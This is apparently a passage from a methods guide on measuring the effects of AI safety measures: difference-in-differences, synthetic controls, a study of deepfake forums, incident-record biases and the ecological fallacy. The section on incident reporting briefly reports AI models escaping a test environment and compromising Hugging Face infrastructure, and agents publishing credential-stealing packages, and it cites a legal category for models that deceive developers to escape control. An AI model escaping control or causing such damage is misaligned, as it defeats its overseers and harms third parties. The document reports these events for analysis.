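The analyst also has to choose which services without the filter to use for comparison. Services that never get it are available throughout, but the company may have left them out for a reason that also affects their trends. Services that get it later may be more similar to those that already have it, but they run out as the release proceeds. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) used counties where Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, had not yet been expanded as the comparison when estimating how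 the expansion affected deaths in four groups of counties.

None of these methods ensures that the trends are parallel. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to state minimum wages and teenage employment between 2001 and 2007. They found a reduction in employment that did not appear in a two-way fixed effects regression allowing for regional differences. But their test on earlier periods gave evidence against parallel trends, so they advise caution about the reduction too.

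Forbidden comparisons do less damage in published research than the invented examples might suggest. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to redo 1,430 regressions from 116 economics papers. Switching to a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's changed the sign of the estimate in 14.9% of comparisons, and switching to imputation changed it in 12.0%. Imputation fits the regression only to untreated observations, then uses it to predict what would have happened to the others without treatment. Many of the estimates that changed sign were close to zero or noisy, and Hull estimates a 0.7% to 2.4% chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors on average 40% larger for methods like Callaway and Sant'Anna's and 9% larger for imputation.

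The problem may be worse for releases by technology companies. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, repeated the exercise for two business journals, whose papers often study platform decisions and new features. The sign changed in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons. For imputation, the clearest predictor of a reversal was having no group that never adopted. His comparisons come from fewer than 30 papers, and dropping a single paper can shift some of the results a lot. We can't tell from either study which method was right in a given case, because a reversal can also arise when the trends were not parallel. Still, a company that plans to release a filter everywhere would find the effect much easier to measure if it held back a few services until the end.

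### Building a comparison group from several

When only one group receives the measure, there may be several untreated groups but none that matches it. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of the untreated groups, chosen to match the treated group's past. Abadie, who helped develop the method, explains it in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021). In the example below, a company adds a filter to one service in quarter 5 and has three other services for comparison.

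| Quarter | Treated service | Service X | Service Y | Service Z | Half X, half Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 38 | 22 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 24 | 41 | 21 |
| 4 | 23 | 22 | 24 | 37 | 23 |
| 5 (filter in place) | 19 | 24 | 24 | 39 | 24 |

Service X's incident rate swings twice as far as the treated service's, and Service Y's doesn't move. The average of the two matches the treated service's rate exactly in the first four quarters. In quarter 5 the average is 24, which serves as the counterfactual. The treated service's actual rate is 19, so the estimated effect is 19 − 24 = −5.

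Difference-in-differences can remove the effect of a shared cause only if that cause changes both groups' incident rates by the same amount. A synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of untreated groups, can also remove the effect of a cause that affects some groups more than others, provided the mix is as sensitive to it as the treated group. This is more likely if the mix matches the treated group's incident rates over a long period before the measure, because the rates of a mix with the wrong sensitivity would have diverged from the treated group's at some point.

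The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the counterfactual always lies within the range of the real groups. Within these limits, a computer finds the mix with the smallest squared distance from the treated group's past, measured on earlier outcomes and usually on other characteristics that help predict them. Most groups get a weight of zero, which makes the result easy to inspect. In a study of how reunification affected West Germany's income per person, the mix was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands.

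The next step is to check how closely the mix matches the treated group before the measure. If the gap is wide, Abadie advises against using the method. A close fit can also mislead, because with few earlier periods, noisy figures and many candidate groups, some mix will match the past by luck and then fail to predict anything. The analyst can test for this by choosing the weights on the first half of the pre-measure record and seeing how well they predict the second half. The weights depend only on data from before the measure, so a company can also publish them before it switches the filter on, which prevents it from picking the mix that gives the most flattering result.

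The candidate groups must be unaffected by the measure, which often conflicts with the need for them to resemble the group that received it. Austria resembles West Germany partly because the two economies are closely connected. If reunification drew trade and investment away from Austria, the synthetic West Germany is too poor and the study understates the economic cost of reunification. Dropping the neighbouring countries would avoid that problem but make the match worse.

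### Ranking the gap against placebo runs

A gap between the treated group and its synthetic control may be due to chance. To check, the analyst runs a permutation test like the one Bertrand and colleagues recommend, building a synthetic control for each untreated group in turn. Some groups are hard to match even before the start date, so a large gap afterwards may only reflect the poor match. Abadie therefore divides each group's average squared gap after the date by its average squared gap before. If the average was 1 before and 25 after, the ratio is 25.

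The p-value is the share of all groups, the treated one included, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated group's. The treated group always counts itself. With J untreated groups, the smallest possible p-value is therefore

1 / (J + 1).

With nine untreated groups, that is 0.10. A low p-value shows only that the treated group was unusual, and it doesn't identify the cause.

### Three forums after a deepfake site closed

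On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. About a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Its operators blamed the loss of a critical service provider. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened next on three forums that stayed open. The forums were 4chan, an anonymous message board, and two that the researchers call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

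Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected 48 weeks of data, from November 2024 to September 2025, 23 of them after the House vote. The treated groups are the topics where people share or request sexual deepfakes. The candidate controls are the other pornographic topics on the same site, which share its traffic, outages and rules. The outcomes are new posts per week and, on the two sites with usernames, newly active contributors (people who had not posted for two months). On 4chan the treated group is a board for requests. They read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts there and classed 86.1% as requests for deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, colleagues and partners.

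The table gives the average weekly gap between each topic and its synthetic control after the House vote.

| Site and topic | Outcome | Weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
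| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Five of the seven outcomes rank first, so each of those five has the smallest p-value its test allows. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure did not suppress sexual deepfakes overall, and that activity moved to other platforms. The evidence that there was no clear fall is stronger than the evidence that activity moved. The increases are harder to interpret, for reasons that differ by site.

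An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and the site came back three days before the House vote. The requests board was below its synthetic control before the outage and rose above it afterwards. Boards may recover from an outage at different speeds, and the data can't separate that from a response to the vote. The study marks the result as significant because 0.100 is the lowest p-value possible with ten boards, but a board picked at random would rank first one time in ten.

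On Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed steeply for a month. That is a long delay if the rise came from users who had lost their usual site in early May. The tag is recent and covers anything made with AI tools, so it may include many images of people who don't exist. Fake images of real people should appear under "fakes" or "celebrities", and neither tag showed a significant change in posts. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro dropped the contributor figures for those two tags because the synthetic controls fitted the earlier weeks badly. They also acknowledge that users may have changed how they label posts. Someone worried about the new law has a reason to avoid "fakes" and "celebrities", and that alone could lower the counts for those tags and raise the count for "AI-generated".

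Website A is the best of the three measures because it has the clearest rules about what belongs in its deepfake section. But posts there began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, before the House had voted or MrDeepfakes had closed. Users may have been reacting early to the bill, which the Senate had passed in February. They may also have been reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which gave websites until 16 March to assess their risk of hosting illegal content.

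Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore moved the start date back to 16 March and reran the analysis, as Abadie recommends when people may have acted early. A date that is too early does no harm, because the method estimates a separate gap for each week and the first few can be zero. The average weekly gap rose from 737.1 to 762.7 for posts and fell from 111.2 to 102.7 for contributors. Both outcomes still ranked first of 27. The ratio of squared gaps after the date to those before it grew about eightfold for both outcomes, to 634.9 for posts and 201.7 for contributors.

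They take this as a sign that the main effect is robust, even if no single date explains when it began. It also counts against the House vote and the closure as the whole cause. If those two events had produced the entire gap, the six added weeks would have contributed nothing, and the average for posts would have dropped to about 585. It rose instead. (The weights changed too, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.)

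A simpler explanation is that deepfakes were growing faster than other pornography throughout the period. Website A's deepfake section was below its synthetic control in November and December 2024 and above it by April, as expected if it had been growing faster all along. Nearly three quarters of the posts in that section's history date from the study period. Better and cheaper image generators would increase activity in the deepfake topics on every site but not in the controls, and the placebo test would then rank those topics first regardless of what Congress did. Repeating the analysis with a false start date in January, using only data from before March, would help show how much of the gap was already developing before March.

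### Did the posts move from the closed site?

Displacement means that a measure moves harm elsewhere instead of preventing it, as the police guards in Buenos Aires may have done with car theft. It is plausible here because MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith on two 2018 American laws against sex trafficking. Two large sex-advertising sites closed within weeks, and advertisements and visitors on offshore sites had increased within months.

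Showing displacement requires counting the activity that disappeared as well as the activity that appeared, but no outcome in the table measures what was lost at MrDeepfakes. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts and 1,880 contributors there over about seven years, or roughly 134 posts a week. The gap on Website A alone is more than five times that. Over 23 weeks, 111 extra contributors a week comes to more than 2,500 people if nobody is counted twice, which is more than had ever contributed to MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier at the end, and people who had only watched there may have started posting elsewhere. Even so, most of the increase looks like growth rather than relocation, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also describe net growth beyond displacement.

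Post counts also measure supply, but much of the harm to victims depends on how many people see the images. If MrDeepfakes had a far larger audience per post than the forums do, its closure could have reduced total views even though posts increased.

The controls may have changed as well. Suppose that 50 posts a week move from a control topic to the deepfake topic on the same site. If that control has all the weight, the gap grows by 100, even though the site's total number of posts hasn't grown. The error can go the other way if people arriving from MrDeepfakes also post in the ordinary topics, which raises the counterfactual and hides part of the increase. On Website B, one post can carry several tags and count in both a treated topic and a control. Controls from a different site would avoid some of this, but they wouldn't share the outages and rule changes that make topics on the same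 site a good match.

The House vote and the closure came a week apart, so the weekly gaps measure their combined effect. The gap of about 737 posts a week on Website A could have arisen, for example, because the closure added 1,037 posts and the law deterred 300. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say in their limitations that they cannot isolate the two effects, but in some of their summaries they say the passage of the Act caused the increase, which the design can't support.

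### Takedown duties since May 2026

The forum data end before the most demanding part of the law took effect. The criminal provisions applied from 19 May 2025, when President Trump signed the Act, but platforms had another year to set up a way for victims to request removal. According to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing that duty on 19 May 2026 and immediately sent warning letters to several platforms. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that a platform must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find known copies, or face fines of up to $53,088 per violation. The forum study therefore can't show whether mandatory removal works. It also found no sign that the three sites were taking deepfakes down under the Act.

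The new duty is hard to evaluate with either of the methods above. It applied to every covered platform from the same day, so there are no late adopters, and a year's notice gave platforms and users time to act early. The obvious comparison group, sites that ignore American law, would be a poor control because banned images are most likely to move there. Website A, which appears to use infrastructure in Belize and honours no takedown requests, would have this problem.

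Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* reports that the Commission's chairman asked platforms to give every request an identifying number. Those numbers would let an analyst measure how quickly platforms remove images. He also asked platforms to consider sharing hashes, digital fingerprints of removed images, with two organisations that work against such abuse. If enough sites checked new uploads against these hashes, researchers could see whether a removed image reappeared elsewhere, which would be more direct evidence of displacement than a rise in posts.

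## Do recorded incidents follow the incidents that happen?

The forum study counted posts directly. Most AI incidents are harder to count, because an incident enters a record only if someone notices it, reports it and persuades whoever keeps the record that it qualifies. The number in the record is therefore a product of three things:

recorded incidents = incident rate × exposure × recording share.

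The recording share is the fraction of incidents that are recorded. Suppose a company adds a filter to a chat service and, in the same update, a button for reporting bad replies. The filter halves the incident rate and the button triples the recording share.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions (millions) | 2 | 2 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 100 | 50 |
| Incidents that happened | 200 | 100 |
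| Recording share | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 30 |

The company's records show 50% more incidents after the measure, even though it halved the number that happened. Any measure that halves incidents will look like a failure if it also more than doubles the share that are recorded. Records can just as easily show an improvement that didn't happen. If managers start to penalise teams for each reported incident and the recorded share drops from 30% to 10%, recorded incidents fall by two thirds even if the actual number stays the same.

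A comparison group removes only part of the problem. With the ratio of rate ratios, and with each change in recording share written as a multiple,

estimated ratio = true ratio × (treated group's change in recording share ÷ comparison group's change).

Comparing the two services cancels out the effect of a news story that doubles reporting on both. It also cancels out growth in use if both services grew by the same percentage, which helps a company that has no exposure figures. But it doesn't cancel out the new button's effect on reporting, because only the treated service has the button. If the comparison service recorded 20 incidents in both periods, the estimated ratio is 1.5, while the true ratio is 0.5.

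Even a rough estimate of the share of incidents that get recorded limits how large this error can be, because the share can't exceed 100%. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that American aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Better reporting could raise that count by at most a tenth, so it could not hide a halving of the true rate. If only 10% of incidents were recorded, better reporting could raise the count tenfold even if the true rate stayed the same.

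### What gets into the main records

The AI Incident Database relies on news coverage. Contributors submit articles, and editors merge all the articles about one event into a single incident. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, as saying that journalists cover only some incidents and contributors submit only some of those. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that searches the web for news reports and classifies them. Because both records depend on journalism, a rise in one doesn't independently confirm a rise in the other.

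Companies know about many incidents that never reach the news. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that companies seldom share them because a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. Legal risk can therefore also change the share of incidents that are recorded. A large verdict against one company could make others write less down, regardless of how often their users are harmed.

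Incidents involving self-driving cars are the best recorded. California requires every company that tests these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The state penalises companies that don't comply. Federal road safety regulators also require crash reports. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls driving the one field of AI where missing exposure figures are largely not a problem.

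The main American rule for the most advanced general-purpose models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York and Illinois have similar laws (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

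Few events qualify as incidents under SB 53. An analysis of the law, published alongside the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, finds that three of its four incident categories require physical harm to have happened already. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer has to judge.

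A report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. It doesn't have to include how much people used the model. The public can't get the reports through records requests, and the state's first summary is due in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025).

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products rather than for the models inside them, and it fits cyberattacks poorly. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but they don't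 bind companies or courts.

Three incidents from 2026 show how this affects the record. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. In May, its agents had flooded a registry of Ruby software packages with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report that incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A regulator counting reports would therefore count only one or two of these three incidents. The Institute for Law & AI suspects that the unclear definition is part of the reason.

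Both laws are meant to bring the worst incidents to officials' attention, and they may well do so. But the records they produce have the same weaknesses for comparing trends as any record of rare events.

### What the yearly counts can't show

The most widely cited yearly totals come from the Stanford AI Index. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports them as 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase in two years. If the use of AI grew by more than that and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, the incident rate fell. If that share rose because journalists became more interested in such stories, the rate fell further. Atherton says the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

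Williams and Scurrell say the totals badly underestimate the harm, and they are surely right that most incidents go unrecorded. They also take the rising curve as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment, but the curve would look the same if safety work were keeping pace and more people were using AI.

A single recorded incident can also cover thousands of harmful outputs. In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let users make sexualised images of real people, and Booth cites an estimate that it produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour. That hourly figure is more than eighteen times the year's 362 incidents, yet a database that merges reports of the same event might give the whole episode one entry. In that case, a measure that stopped such an episode after an hour instead of a week would prevent a great deal of harm without changing the count.

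Changes in the types of incidents recorded are also hard to interpret. Recorded incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving malicious users have risen eightfold since 2022. Recorded discrimination incidents may have fallen because biased hiring software became rarer, or because reporters turned their attention to deepfakes.

### Testing news reports against compulsory ones

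Researchers can use California's collision reports to check how well news-based records follow events. Abraham and colleagues did this as part of a larger project that borrowed from disease surveillance and aimed to place each type of AI incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "endemic" and finally "rare and mitigated". They compared 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, with the state's reports from 2019 onwards.

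The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports in a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the news series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months made the correlation statistically significant.

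The phases agreed little better. The two records put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a pair of classifications achieves:

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A search for dates when the average level shifted found three in the news data and five in the state data, with only two in common.

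These results are a serious warning about news-based records, but small counts contribute to the mismatch as well as selective journalism. Suppose that collisions averaged 9 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and that the database picked up one in twelve at random. The correlation would be only about 0.45, because a count that is usually 0 or 1 can't closely track changes in the monthly total. More than half the months had no incident in the database, which put them in a phase that never occurred in the state record, so the two records could not have matched in those months. In the remaining 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance.

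The two records also cover different things. The 75 incidents come from several places and include a navigation app's directions during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software, neither of which would appear in a list of Californian test collisions. So the correlation of 0.123 reflects differences in definition and geography as well as what reporters find newsworthy, and the study can't separate these influences.

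Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by the miles that companies reported. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents in 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat. The rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, which would add up to about 1.1 over the four years, but the trend was far from statistically significant (p = 0.274). They conclude that growing deployment rather than growing risk explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but these data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

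The calculation is questionable because it divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California. If companies expanded faster outside California, it overstates the later rates. Dividing California's own collision reports by those miles would have avoided this mismatch.

### The Cruise suspension

In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. In the state's data, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but in the news data, the average level of autonomous-vehicle incidents rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the following six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute this rise to a burst of media coverage.

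Anyone judging the suspension by news reports would have concluded that it made things slightly worse. The rise was well within normal variation, so media coverage may not fully explain it. But the rise fits poorly with an assumption elsewhere in the study that media attention after a crash fades too quickly to bias the driving data. Because of that assumption, the driving analysis doesn't adjust for media attention.

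The suspension prevented collisions, as intended, by keeping Cruise's cars parked. The fall in collisions therefore doesn't show whether the cars became safer per mile.

### Thirty-nine before-and-after tests

The suspension was one of 17 events that Abraham and colleagues tested in the driving data, along with fatal crashes, federal policies and new deployments. For each event, they compared the average level of recorded incidents in the six months before and the six months after. None of the 17 changes was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Recorded incidents fell after three of the eight events that they expected to reduce them and rose after three of the nine that they expected to increase them.

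They treat this null result as informative and suggest that companies react so fast that a shock and the response to it fall in the same six months. Uber, for example, stopped testing within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018. Companies may react that fast, but the test had almost no chance of finding an effect. Seventy-five incidents in 128 months averages three or four every six months. If four incidents happen in a year and the underlying rate stays the same, all four will fall in the first half one time in sixteen, or about 6% of the time. So even a drop from four to zero would not meet the usual 5% standard.

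For deepfakes they had 296 incidents, from March 2017 to September 2025, but no official record and no equivalent of mileage. They used a count model to predict each month's incidents from the date, Google searches for "deepfake" and the popularity of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning programs. They measured risk as the amount by which the actual count exceeded the prediction, and compared it in the three months before and after each of 22 laws, company policies and international agreements. A minority of the changes were statistically significant. The table gives the six changes they report in detail, in standard deviations, with p-values corrected for multiple testing.

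| Event | Date | Change in measured risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's deepfake detection contest | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California deepfake laws | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
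| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues write that TikTok's policy worked. They conclude from it that rules that reach a platform can suppress deepfakes, while broad laws and declarations can't reach anonymous users. They may be right, but this test is very weak evidence for that conclusion.

In 2020 the database was recording 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month across all platforms worldwide. The three months before TikTok's policy and the three months after it would each contain about one incident, so a single news story could decide the result. The timing is also wrong, because the paper's own search for shifts in the data dates the start of the low period to July 2020, the month before the policy, and labels it "COVID-era suppression". The same method finds an almost equally large rise after Facebook's contest, so a reader who credits TikTok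 with the fall should also blame Facebook for the rise.

The underlying problem is that neither set of tests has a comparison group, so a change in recorded incidents may come from the true rate, exposure or the recording share, whatever effect the policy had. The tests use searches for "deepfake" and the popularity of software to adjust for exposure and the recording share, but nobody knows how closely these measures track either one. When Abraham and colleagues grouped the events into four waves, the first two coincided with significant *increases* in risk, which they attribute to an existing upward trend. Their test can't separate a policy's effect from such a trend, for these waves or for TikTok. In an appendix they call the results descriptive and note that other events may overlap with the ones they tested, which is fairer than the account in the main text.

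A better test would compare deepfakes on TikTok with those on platforms that kept their old rules, using incidents that the same editors collected. Changes in news interest that affected all the platforms equally would then cancel out. But with so few incidents in 2020, we would still have learned very little from the comparison.

### What should incidents be divided by?

Outside driving, it is often unclear what counts as exposure. Abraham and colleagues measured the availability of deepfake tools by counting the stars users gave to software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halving each star's weight every two years. Between February and September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate of any period they identified. The number of stars had also grown, so the risk adjusted for availability was close to its historical average. Abraham and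 colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky relative to their availability or stars had grown faster than actual use.

Santoro, who advised the project, calls this the denominator problem. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of synthetic files, of people who see them, or of situations in which they could do harm, and nobody counts any of these. In hiring, nearly every Fortune 500 company uses software to track applicants, but the useful figure would be the number of hiring decisions that AI influences, which employers don't have to disclose.

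A hospital could count, for example, every output of a model, every decision a clinician makes in response to one, or every patient encounter in which AI plays any part. Encounters are the easiest to count from existing data, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one. Decisions are closest to the point where AI affects care, though most health records don't yet flag them.

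The choice of denominator can change the trend as well as the level. Suppose a hospital has 10 adverse events in 1,000 encounters, which involve 5,000 AI-assisted decisions and 200,000 model outputs. That is 10 events per thousand encounters, 2 per thousand decisions or 0.05 per thousand outputs. If a software update then doubles the number of outputs by generating more in the background, the rate per output halves without any patient being safer. Similarly, users who get a refusal from a chatbot's filter often rephrase and try again, and the extra messages can lower the rate of incidents per message even if each user encounters as much harm as before.

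The best denominator for judging a safety measure is one that the measure can't change, such as the number of people who had access to the service. It also has to cover the same places, products and dates as the incidents.

### Partial repairs

Some recording errors, such as those caused by delay, are predictable enough to correct. In the driving data, incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database, so counts for the latest months are too low. This makes any recent safety measure look more effective than it was. The usual correction is to divide the count so far by the share of incidents normally recorded by that point. If a month has 6 incidents on record and 40% are usually recorded by then, the estimate is 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15.

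For deepfakes since 2021, about 98% of the incidents were recorded within four months, so Abraham and colleagues corrected only the last four months and never multiplied a count by more than five. The method assumes that reporting delays don't change. If a new law makes companies report faster, the correction will inflate the recent months and make the law look harmful. The method also can't recover incidents that nobody ever reports.

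Changing the definition of an incident can make the number of reports jump. California may soon provide an example. In November 2026 the state published recommendations, not yet law, that include wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI wants the state to count autonomous cyberattacks by a model, and any escape from its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. Officials would learn much more about dangerous events, but the number of reports would jump in the first year even if AI had become safer.

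The state could avoid that confusion by marking which reports would also have qualified under the old definition and publishing both totals. Definitions based on observable events would also help, because a developer's opinion of what counts as a catastrophic risk can change from year to year. The AI Incident Database has the same problem on a smaller scale, since McGregor says its editors still constantly refine their criteria for inclusion.

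A company that keeps its raw logs can apply one definition to the whole period by running a single version of a classifier over conversations from before and after the measure, rather than comparing the labels reviewers gave at the time. Researchers have done something similar with the AI Incident Database, using a language model to sort all its incidents by type of harm and severity. This makes the categories consistent, but it can't add incidents that no journalist covered. A company's logs don't depend on journalists or user reports.

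The classifier will still make mistakes, and false alarms matter most when incidents are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of true incidents and also flags 50 harmless sessions per million. If the true rate falls from 100 to 50 per million, the measured rate falls from 80 + 50 = 130 to 40 + 50 = 90, so a 50% reduction looks like a 31% reduction. The company can correct for this by having people check random samples of flagged and unflagged sessions from each period, although finding many missed incidents requires a very large sample of unflagged sessions.

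A study that uses a classifier to count incidents needs to check what share the classifier catches both before and after a filter is introduced, because the filter may change how people write. Users who learn to disguise requests from the filter may also disguise them from the classifier, which would then catch a smaller share of incidents just as the filter takes effect. No classifier can find harm that leaves no trace in the conversation, such as a fraud that someone commits later with a chatbot's help.

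## Can group trends show what happened to individual users?

Suppose a company recorded every incident and every session correctly. If its figures were totals for a country or a product, it could still struggle to say whom a safety measure had helped. The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring what is true of individuals from what is true of group averages. ("Ecological" is an old word in sociology for data about areas instead of people.)

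### Robinson's literacy figures

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to measure how strongly race and birthplace correlated with illiteracy among people aged ten and over. He calculated each correlation for individuals, for the 48 states, and for nine large regions.

| | Individuals | 48 states | 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
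| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black Americans and 3% of white Americans were illiterate, so the correlation between being Black and being illiterate is positive but weak among individuals. The state figures make it look nearly four times as strong. For immigrants, the state figures show a correlation in the wrong direction. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the country, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.

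Area totals leave out the information that would prevent this mistake. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents in the age range, but those totals aren't enough to work out how many of the 76,000 were illiterate. About 4,000 were, and the totals would be the same if none or all of them had been.

Robinson also gave a formula for the gap. Let r be the correlation among all individuals, r_w the average correlation among individuals within the same area, and r_e the correlation between area averages. Then

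r_e = [r − √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²) × r_w] ÷ (a × b),

where a² and b² are the shares of the variation in each characteristic that lie between areas. Suppose both shares are 9%, so a and b are 0.3, and the correlation among individuals is 0.20. If the correlation within areas is 0.15, the correlation between areas is about 0.71. If the correlation within areas is 0.25, the correlation between areas is about −0.31. The formula divides by 0.09, which turns a small difference within areas into a large one between them.

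This happens because averaging cancels out most of the differences between people within an area, so the averages mainly reflect differences between areas. Averaging over larger areas cancels out more of the individual differences, which is why the correlations are further from zero for the nine regions than for the states.

### When group figures do reveal individual rates

Robinson concluded that researchers could not use group correlations in place of individual ones. Statisticians have since worked out when group data can reveal the average for each type of person. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, start from an identity that always holds. Applied to a chat service with an optional safeguard, and assuming that all users are equally active, it is

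region's rate = share with safeguard × their rate + share without × their rate.

The company knows the region's rate and the two shares, but not the two rates on the right. Kuriwaki and McCartan compare this to Holland's problem of the unobserved outcome. Having several regions seems to help:

| Region | Users with the safeguard | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 8.0 |
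| 3 | 80% | 6.8 |

A straight line through these points reaches 10 where nobody has the safeguard and 6 where everybody does, so the safeguard appears to cut a user's incident rate by 40%. But the figures fit just as well if the safeguard does nothing and users with and without it have the same incident rate within each region. Perhaps schools in region 3 teach children about online risks, which lowers the incident rate and prompts parents to turn on the safeguard.

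The straight line gives the right answer if each type of user has the same average rate in every region, regardless of the region's size and how many users there have the safeguard. Kuriwaki and McCartan use the 1968 presidential election to show how wrong the line can be otherwise. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for George Wallace, who ran as a segregationist. But in North Carolina he did better in counties with more Black residents, so someone who looked only at the county figures could wrongly conclude that Black voters favoured him. White voters supported him more strongly where more Black people lived. In neighbouring South Carolina, he did worse in counties with more Black residents.

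Adjusting for other characteristics of each area can make the condition more believable, but it is still hard to meet. Kuriwaki and McCartan tried several methods on elections where they knew the true answer, and all the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups voted.

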